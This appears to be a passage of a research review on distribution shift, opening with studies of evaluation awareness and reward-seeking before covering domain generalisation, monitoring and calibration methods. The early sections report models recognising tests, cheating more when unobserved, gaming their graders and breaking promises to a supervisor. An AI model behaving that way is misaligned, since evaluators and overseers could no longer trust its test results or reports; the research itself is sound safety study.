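A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. Developers who count only explicit mentions can therefore miss cases of recognition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use, but cautions that not mentioning a test does not prove that Beam was unaware of it.

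The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models could take more covert actions after researchers removed their reasoning about being tested.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real tasks at OpenAI. The tasks were long, and the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles along the way. All six responded correctly less often in the tests than in real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially,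 in opposite directions depending on whether the information was true or false. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Measuring only how often a model treats a situation as a test is therefore too coarse, because its behaviour can depend on what it thinks the test measures.

A small experiment with newer models found a large effect in the more worrying direction, with a model behaving better when told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added sentence described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence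 also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that recognising a test often affects the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found internal signs of test recognition linked to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit records, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% figure to correct the audit's results.

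### Does variety produce the intended goal?

In CoinRun, adding a little variety to the right part of training largely solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety also helped in safety training: adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chats made models improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the chats never required the tools. One might therefore hope that if a system trains in enough different environments, only the intended behaviour will work in all of them.

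*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. It presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader (the program or person that scores the model) will reward and doing that.

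Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, divided equally among the environments. With 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be rewarded in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can be rewarded in only 10. A strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, can be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so greater variety gives it an advantage over narrow habits. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first.

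Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking can grow during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to the CoinRun agent, which also behaved correctly in training for the wrong reason. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They then trained each version further on artificial documents that gave it a belief about what its grader rewards. Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

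| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke it if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the supposed grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The study used a single training run and did not vary how diverse the training was, so it does not test van der Weij and colleagues' prediction. The result may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

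If the prediction is right, variety can remove some wrong goals but not reward-seeking. Moving the coin worked because it created levels in which running to the right earned nothing. No added environment can do the same to reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward behaves like one with the intended goal when the grader rewards what the developers intend, and scores higher when the grader makes a mistake. It can score lower only if it misjudges the grader or spends effort working out what the grader rewards. Variety is still useful because it favours the intended behaviour over narrow habits, but favouring the intended behaviour over reward-seeking requires something else, such as more accurate rewards or training that does not depend on a grader. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in environments that encourage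 it, and they consider rewards that agree with the constitution a separate, necessary step.

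## Can training prepare a system for environments it has not seen?

Developers who have no data from a future environment must guess what it will have in common with the environments they know. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pooled training data, which relies on the simplest guess, that future data will look like that pool. Research on domain generalisation ("domain" means environment) looks for training methods based on better guesses. No method works for every shift, so each needs an assumption about what will stay the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that nobody can test that assumption in advance.

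### More varied data

The most direct strategy is to widen the training data until the new environment no longer looks new. Developers can collect data in more places, generate synthetic examples, or augment the data by adding altered copies of existing examples. If t is a random alteration, such as a change in brightness, training with augmentation minimises

average over training examples (x, y) of E_t[loss(f(t(x)), y)]

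Data augmentation applies a transformation t to an input but keeps its label y, so the model learns to ignore whatever t changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Removing a feature helps if it is a shortcut but does harm if it is useful. For example, randomly changing the colours of tissue slides can hide which laboratory stained them, but it can also hide colours that help with the diagnosis.

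*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews alterations to training pictures that target particular correlations. One arranges several photographs in a grid and crops the result, so that objects appear less often with their usual backgrounds. Another uses a Fourier transform to split a picture into waves. It keeps the phase of the waves, which captures mostly structure, and mixes their amplitudes, which capture mostly style, with those of another picture. The review also cites a study in which simulated pictures of military vehicles improved detection when real pictures were scarce, and more variety among the simulated pictures improved it further.

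More data helps only if it varies in the ways that matter in the new environment. The robot model trained on LIBERO-Plus's variations was no better at handling a different set of changes. In the pneumonia study, adding data from a second hospital could even create a shortcut if nearly all the cases came from one hospital. Training on synthetic images can also introduce a shift, because they differ from real ones.

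The effect of scale is harder to judge because other things usually change with it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the robustness of recent pathology encoders to larger and more diverse training data. But the encoders also grew larger and training methods improved over the same period.

### The worst loss over known groups

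Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss in the group where the model does worst:

min over f of max over g of E[loss(f(X), Y) | group g]

The algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses. If the new environment is a mixture of the known groups, as the method assumes, the loss there cannot exceed the loss in the worst group.

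Whether group DRO avoids a shortcut depends on how the groups are defined. In the earlier example of two scanners, hospital A sent 900 malignant and 100 benign slides, and hospital B sent the reverse. If the groups are the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, a rule based on the scanner is wrong for every slide in the two small groups, while a rule based on the tissue is wrong for 15% of slides in each group, so group DRO selects the tissue rule. But if the groups are the two hospitals, the scanner rule is wrong for 10% of slides in each and the tissue rule for 15%, so group DRO selects the scanner rule. The groups have to separate the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails, so a developer usually has to suspect the shortcut before defining them.

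Large neural networks cause a further problem because they can fit their training data perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, but the network may still fail on new examples from a small group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO needed strong regularisation to work with such networks. With either a heavy penalty on large parameters or an early stop to training, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

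### Removing a shortcut after training

Other methods correct a model that has already learned a shortcut. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of the network, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned the useful feature and that the last layer gives it too little weight. The smallest group limits the size of this set. If there are four groups and the smallest has five examples, the set can have at most 20.

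Counterfactual knowledge distillation aims to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without using group labels. A program alters each training image slightly until the model changes its answer, and a teacher, such as a medical expert, judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the correct answer is still the same, the model was probably relying on a shortcut, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. This can work even when no example in the original data contradicts the shortcut, but it requires a reliable teacher and a program that makes realistic changes.

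*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared these two methods with group DRO and two others, using little data and very strong shortcuts. Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved performance most consistently. Sidney Bender co-wrote the study and helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The other four methods depended on group labels, and a tool for finding the groups automatically worked poorly when the smaller groups had very few examples.

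Validation scores in this study were much higher than test scores, so a developer with the same data could not reliably choose settings for any of the methods or tell whether the correction had worked.

### Relations that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, tries to detect shortcuts by comparing environments, without anyone having to name them. A network φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w predicts the answer from these features. With R_e as the expected loss in training environment e, the objective is

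min over φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w must be the best classifier for φ in every e

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a system to use features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. A feature fails this condition if its relation to the answer differs between environments, because each environment then has a different best classifier. IRM assumes that a relation shared by all the training environments will also hold in a new environment.

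*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) illustrates this with coloured handwritten digits, which the system must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses the same data and lists the exact settings. The researchers flip 25% of the labels at random, so someone who reads every digit perfectly would match 75% of the labels. They then colour each digit red or green, and vary how often the colour matches the label.

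| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the digit's shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by its colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary training produces a network that relies on colour, because colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled training images. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can reject colour because it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. If colour had been correct 90% of the time in both, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it. In the original experiment, a network trained with IRM did worse than an ordinary one in the training environments, but it relied less on colour and did better in the test environment.

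The exact condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σ_e [R_e(φ) + λ · (size of the gradient of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

Here φ produces the prediction, and w only rescales it. The gradient is zero in an environment if slightly rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss there. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that this version can miss the invariant solution even in a simple problem with two binary features, and that neural networks fail in much the same way on the coloured digits.

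Choosing λ and the other settings is also difficult. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on each of the three coloured environments in turn. When they chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used accuracy in the test environment instead, the figures were 70.2% and 58.5%. IRM could therefore find much better solutions, but accuracy in the training environments did not show which settings produced them.

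### Using only causes

Causal theory can explain why some relations should stay the same across environments. If a disease develops by a fixed biological mechanism, its causes should predict it in the same way everywhere, while its recorded symptoms may depend on local diagnostic habits. If the data include all direct causes of the outcome and the mechanism stays fixed, a model that uses only these causes has the lowest possible worst-case loss over arbitrary changes to the features.

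Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tabular tasks, most of them from Gardner and colleagues' collection. They used published research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education, sex, marital status and past smoking among the causes. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because diabetes can also change them, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

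In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, in both familiar and new environments. Within measurement error, they also lost no more accuracy than the cause-only models when moved to new environments. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to those that are its causes improved accuracy in new environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the selected features.

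The strict selection discarded a lot of information. For predicting deaths in hospital, it kept only five of 7,491 features. But the broader selection, with 1,445 features, also did worse than the full set, so excessive strictness does not fully explain the result.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, offer another explanation. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the supposed causes had an unstable relation to the answer, while many of the other features had a stable one. For instance, place of birth and race were classed as causes of income, but their relation to income varied strongly between environments. Unrecorded variables could produce this pattern even if the features are real causes.

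Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which restricting the features does help:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. The full model, which used all features, did better when s stayed at 1 in the test, and the restricted model, which used only x, did better when s became −1. If x and r are independent with mean zero, and V is the variance of b·r, the squared error apart from the noise is (s − 1)²V for the full model and s²V for the restricted model. The full model is therefore more accurate as long as s stays above ½, that is, as long as the relation keeps more than half its strength. The simulation separates stable from unstable features, which is arguably the distinction that matters for prediction. It does not separate causes from other features, because r also influences y in the formula.

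Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they question whether its assumptions hold in data like theirs. Predicting from causes alone lowers accuracy when environments differ a little, but helps when the other relations collapse or reverse. No such collapse or reversal occurred in any of the 16 tasks.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test, DomainBed, from seven image collections, including the coloured digits. They compared ordinary training with eight special methods, hiding one environment at a time and training on the rest. Every method used the same network architectures and had 20 attempts at tuning. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy in the hidden environments.

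| Method | Tuned on the training environments | Tuned by leaving out one training environment at a time | Tuned on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Best special method | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, probably because it used a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared a new method with a weak version of ordinary training.

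DomainBed shows that a developer who doesn't know what will change should first try good ordinary training, but it doesn't rule out that the special methods sometimes help. In most of the collections, the environments differ in style or viewpoint but probably not in the relation between picture and answer, so methods designed to remove unstable relations had little to correct. Group DRO also treated whole environments as groups, which can leave a shortcut in place, as in the example of the two hospitals.

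### Foundation models and "unseen" data

Foundation models have changed the comparison because they are trained on far more varied data. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned images across the web and can classify pictures without further training. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP without further training, after ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters, and after fine-tuning with the paper's own method, GMixout. At each stage, GMixout trains only about a tenth of the parameters, chosen at random, and holds the rest at a moving average of their earlier values.

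| Test | CLIP as released | Ordinary fine-tuning | GMixout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, styles not used in fine-tuning | 70.1 | 61.5 | 72.6 |
| Wildlife photographs, familiar cameras | 11.5 | 46.5 | 51.8 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 12.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet, standard test | 68.2 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet, average of four shifted tests | 59.1 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The wildlife scores are macro-F1, which gives every species equal weight, and the others are accuracies in per cent. DomainNet contains images in several styles, including photographs, sketches and paintings. Fine-tuning CLIP on one style made it worse at the others. On wildlife photographs, fine-tuning nearly tripled the score even at new cameras, because CLIP had been poor at this task. Fine-tuning therefore seems to help most where the original training prepared the model least. GMixout avoided the losses on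 DomainNet and ImageNet, but it scored only 1.6 to 2.5 points higher than CLIP without fine-tuning.

The DomainNet styles may not have been new to CLIP. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, argue that web-scale training data probably contain most of the environments in existing benchmarks, so the benchmarks overstate how well models trained on such data handle unseen ones. They cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who retrained CLIP on natural images only and found that its accuracy on shifted tests fell to about the level of models trained only on ImageNet. This is good evidence that CLIP's robustness came largely from training on images similar to those in the tests.

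Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The further a dataset was from ImageNet in its pictures and class names, the less CLIP gained from fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.76). On the most distant datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

They also made CLIP "forget" the styles in DomainNet by training it until it could not distinguish those pictures from random noise. Average accuracy on the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, compared with 49.7% after similar training without the forgetting. They then fine-tuned this model on ImageNet with Wise-FT, a method intended to preserve robustness. Accuracy on the standard test rose from 48.8% to 72.9%, but accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of the same objects, fell from 52.7% to 43.0%. This test is only a rough substitute for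 unseen data, because a model that has learned to confuse sketches with noise may do worse on them than one that has never been trained on sketches.

Son and colleagues' own method, which lets the network represent style but trains the classifier to ignore it, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R to 62.2% after the forgetting. However, the training included 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, so some of the test styles may again have been familiar.

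A model may do well on sketches because it generalises or because it has seen millions of them. The reason matters when someone uses a benchmark score to predict performance on pictures that are rare on the web, such as those from a factory's own cameras, but not to someone who only uses the model on sketches. CLIP's low score on wildlife photographs is a better guide to its performance on rare pictures than its high score on DomainNet.

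### Targeted training for pathology encoders

Training can prepare a system well for a specific change if developers can show it the same object before and after that change. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* did this for seven pathology encoders with the public dataset PLISM. PLISM contains samples of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven machines, which makes 91 combinations. Software has aligned the images, so researchers can cut out tiles that show the same spot under different conditions.

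At each training step, the encoder receives 900 tiles under one combination of scanner and stain, and the 900 matching tiles under another. For each tile i in the first set, it has to find its match in the second. Apart from some extra weighting, the loss is

−log[exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]

where s_ij is the similarity between the embeddings of tile i in the first set and tile j in the second, and τ is a constant. All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so only the tissue can reveal the match. The researchers trained less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder contains, and needed no diagnostic labels.

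The mean Robustness Index, which measures whether similar embeddings share a disease rather than a medical centre, rose for all seven encoders. The gain ranged from 0.048 for Virchow2, which started at 0.861, to 0.366 for Phikon-v2, which started at 0.470. The encoders also matched tiles better when the scanners or stains were new to them. For new stains, they found the right tile among 256 candidates 88% to 93% of the time, up from 56% to 83%. The average AUC on 38 slide classification tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

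Some results got worse. For four of the seven encoders, the confidence of classifiers built on the embeddings matched their accuracy less well than before. Scores on TCGA-uniform, a set of cancer images from a large American archive, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. In that archive, each code for the source of a sample stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the cancer type can be inferred from the source. The encoders may have lost this shortcut or useful biological information, and the experiments do not show which. They could have lost biological information because tiles with different stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

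The researchers also used the Robustness Index to decide when to stop training, so the gains they measured with it are somewhat optimistic. They did not test diagnostic accuracy in patients, and all training images came from one institution.

Filiot and colleagues' results suggest that such gains can extend to new hospitals. Their fine-tuning raised the mean index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's embeddings of images from five Dutch hospitals clustered by medical centre before fine-tuning and by tumour and normal tissue afterwards, although none of those hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. The paper does not describe the training method or data, so other researchers cannot repeat the work.

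These methods succeed where more general ones struggle because developers know what will change and can vary it while keeping the tissue almost the same. The same approach could work for changes in microphones or cameras, but not for changes in patient population, because nobody can record the same patient as a member of a different population.

### One broad model or one for each site

A developer who expects to deploy at many different sites can train one broad model for all of them or fit a model to each. A broad model can be used at a new hospital without local labels. It may also rely less on features specific to any one hospital, provided that the hospital a case came from does not predict its label in the training data. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on both main sources did as well at Mount Sinai as the network trained only on Mount Sinai data, and almost as well at NIH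 as the one trained only on NIH data.

Fitting a model to a site makes sense when the relation between input and answer differs there, because only local labels can reveal the difference. In the census data, labels for 32 people from a new state were enough to improve predictions. The wildlife results also suggest that training on pictures from a site helps there. After ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP scored 46.5 at cameras that had supplied training pictures and 36.4 at new ones. Without fine-tuning, it scored about the same on both groups, so the new cameras were probably not much harder. But a locally fitted model can learn local shortcuts, and a small hospital may have too few cases to train or test it properly.

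Developers can also combine the two approaches by training several candidate models on broad data and using a few local labels to choose between them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their example, a developer wants to predict skin cancer in a new population with a different skin tone. One candidate model uses only causes of the disease, and another adds a symptom that may look different in the new population. The developer can use local data to check whether the symptom is still useful.

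Let Δ be the smallest gap in error between the best candidate and any other, K the number of candidates, and n the number of local labels. Kostin and colleagues proved that a careful procedure can match the best candidate if Δ is at least on the order of

log(K) / n

This result requires plenty of broad training data and a limited shift in the inputs. No procedure can reliably detect a much smaller gap. With twice as many labels, a developer can therefore detect a gap half as large. Knowledge about causes is most useful under large shifts, because the candidates then differ more.

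To choose between a broad model and a fitted one, researchers would need to compare them at sites known to have contributed no data to the broad model's training. They could test the broad model unchanged, the broad model fine-tuned on 50, 500 or 5,000 local cases, and a model trained only on local data. The test cases should come from a later period, ideally one that includes a change of equipment, because a fitted model may lose its advantage when the site changes. If the fitted model overtakes the broad one after 50 cases and stays ahead, most hospitals should fit their own. If it takes 5,000 cases, only large hospitals could fit their own, and the rest would be better off with the broad model.

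## Can failures be predicted, detected and corrected after release?

The operator of a released system usually has plenty of new inputs but receives the correct answers late or not at all. Without those answers, every method of predicting or detecting failures depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

### Searching existing test data for weak spots

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a stability analysis that searches a test set for the change in conditions that would hurt a finished model most. A reviewer chooses variables Z whose distribution must stay fixed and variables W whose distribution may change. With V for everything else, the data follow

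P(V,W,Z) = P(V|W,Z) P(W|Z) P(Z)

and only the middle factor changes. If Z is the patients' age and illness and W is whether doctors ordered a certain blood test, the analysis covers hospitals that treat the same kinds of patient but test them more or less often.

The reviewer also chooses a share s of the patients, such as 40%. The method then finds the subsample of that size with the highest average loss in which Z is distributed as in the full sample:

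worst-case loss = max over h of (1/s) E[h(W,Z) μ(W,Z)], where E[h(W,Z) | Z] = s

Here μ(W,Z) is the expected loss for patients with given values of W and Z, and h(W,Z) is the fraction of those patients in the subsample.

Suppose half of the patients are old, and doctors test a fifth of each age group. Among young patients, the model is wrong for 2% of the untested and 10% of the tested. Among old patients, it is wrong for 6% of the untested and 20% of the tested. Its overall error is 6.2%. If the age mix is held fixed, the worst 40% of patients includes all the tested patients and an equal number of untested ones, and the model's error on this group is 9.5%. If the age mix could change too, the worst 40% would be three-quarters old, with an error of 10.5%, and the reviewer could not tell how much of the increase came from testing habits.

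Subbaswamy and colleagues used data from one hospital to predict how accurate a sepsis model would be at another. At the first hospital, 11% of emergency patients received a certain laboratory test. In the 39% of the sample on which the model performed worst, 23% received it, the same rate as at the second hospital. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as on this subsample. This is one success in a favourable case, since the hospitals belonged to the same network and had similar patients. The analysis also suggested that the model would do worse where doctors order the test widely rather than selectively.

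The method can change how often recorded events occur, but it cannot add events that are missing from the data, so data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care. It also assumes that P(V|W,Z) stays the same. Evaluating very small subsamples requires a lot of data, and the method may underestimate the loss in them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

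An operator with unlabelled data from a new site can try to estimate a model's accuracy there from its confidence. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) first uses labelled validation data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of the validation examples, the developer picks the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of those examples, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 75% of the new examples, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Other methods use agreement between models, because separately trained models tend to disagree more on data where they make more mistakes.

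Both signals fail when the models share a shortcut. In the earlier example of two scanners, models that rely on the scanner would all call every slide at the third hospital malignant with 90% confidence, and would be wrong on half of them.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A negative value means that the method tended to give worse models higher scores. The table shows the four methods that did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same after small changes to the input. COTT compares a model's predictions with how often each answer occurs in the validation data.

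| Shifted data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, newly collected version | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

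Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on groups like the one in the last row to shortcuts, because models are often confident and wrong on such groups. Five methods worked well when they tested them on single categories of pictures without a strong shortcut. COTT was not among those five, and its reversal may have a simpler cause. A perfect model would classify every patient in the last row as ill, and COTT would treat such one-sided predictions as a sign of a large shift.

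No method has proved best for every shift. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, prefer the nuclear norm, which is high when a model is confident about individual images and spreads its predictions over many classes. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it reached 0.93 on the damaged CIFAR-10 images but only 0.26 on the newly collected version of ImageNet.

Ranking models is also easier than estimating how accurate one of them is. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that estimated and true error rates differed by 6.5 to 14.9 percentage points on average, depending on the method. The paper's method, FRAP, which combines the model's predictions with those of CLIP, had the smallest average error, followed by COTT at 6.7 points. CLIP's predictions explain only part of this result. When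 random predictions replaced them, FRAP was off by 8.1 points, still less than seven of the nine older methods. An estimate that is typically off by 6.5 points can warn of a collapse in accuracy, but it cannot establish that a model is within a tolerance of 5 points.

A silent trial measures performance directly. The system makes predictions on live data, nobody acts on them, and the operator later compares them with the outcomes. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models in which the AUC was generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past records. One possible reason is that some data in the hospital's archive were not yet available when the models made their predictions.

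### Watching for drift

Once a system is in use, a monitor can compare recent inputs or predictions with earlier ones. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) distinguishes such comparisons from methods that track the error rate, which require correct answers. A typical monitor calculates the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm if that probability is below a limit such as 5%.

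An alarm is evidence that the data have changed, but not that the change is harmful. If half of a hospital's patients used to be over 65 and 50.5% of the next 100,000 are, the monitor raises an alarm about a change that hardly matters. If 56% of the next 200 are over 65, it raises no alarm. A monitor that tested 91 inputs separately would raise between four and five false alarms per check on average. Even a large change is harmless if the correct answers and the model's predictions do not depend on it.

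*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated monitoring with past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and its detector compared the distributions of a model's predictions. The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin heart test, but it did when another hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a test for heart failure. The model's AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

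The length of the comparison period also affects whether a shift is detected. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows. A long window dilutes a brief disturbance, while a short one contains fewer patients, so its results are noisier.

Some harmful changes affect groups that aren't identified in the data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-screening system that passes its tests on varied patients and is then used mainly in hospitals with poorer imaging. Monitoring could in principle reveal the change, but hospitals often don't record the relevant attributes.

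Concept shift can be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19, which would overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated. If the patients' images looked the same as before, comparing inputs would not reveal the change. The error would become clear only as fewer patients died than the model predicted.

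*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor designed to raise alarms only for shifts that reduce accuracy. It too can miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Operators can obtain some labels by checking a random sample, which is especially important when a system works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual comparisons between radiologists' reports are no longer possible once radiologists stop reading the images, and suggests that they re-read a random selection. If they re-read 300 X-rays that the system reported as normal and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among such X-rays was below about 1%. The sample has to be random rather than based on staff reports, because staff report only a small share of the problems they encounter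 with medical devices.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, passing uncertain cases to a person. This works only if its confidence still reflects how likely it is to be right. In the example with two scanners, a model that had learned both the scanner and the tissue feature would be 98% confident about slides from scanner A that looked malignant and 61% confident about the rest. If it answered only when at least 90% confident, it would answer for half of the slides at the third hospital and be right on 85% of those, despite being 98% confident.

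Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and aims for the set to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer needs n labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For each example, the score is

s_i = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct answer)

Let q be the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, when the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With 99 examples, q is the 90th lowest score. The set for a new case contains every answer whose score is at most q. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the set contains that answer with probability at least 90%. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets may be too large to be useful.

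Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a program for street cameras produces prediction sets that contain the correct answer for 91% of daytime pictures and 71% of night pictures. If 5% of the labelled examples were taken at night, the average is 90%, as guaranteed. In a city where half of the pictures are taken at night, it is 81%.

Importance weighting can restore the coverage guarantee under covariate shift if the operator knows the right weights and has labelled pictures from both day and night, but it cannot correct for concept shift. A small prediction set does not prove safety either, because a confidently wrong model can produce a set whose only answer is wrong.

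### Correcting for a new prevalence

Label shift has an exact correction. Let π be the share of patients with the disease in the training data and π′ the share where the system is used. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with input X has the disease are

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [π / (1−π)]

Under label shift, the first factor stays the same, so the operator only has to replace the second:

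new odds = old odds × [π′/(1−π′)] / [π/(1−π)]

Suppose a system trained at a prevalence of 20% gives a patient a score of 0.50, or odds of 1, and the prevalence is now 2%. The prior odds have fallen from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, a ratio of 0.082. Multiplying the patient's old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.082, or a probability of about 0.075. A hospital that wants an alarm only when the disease is more likely than not would have to raise the cut-off on the original scores from 0.50 to about 0.92.

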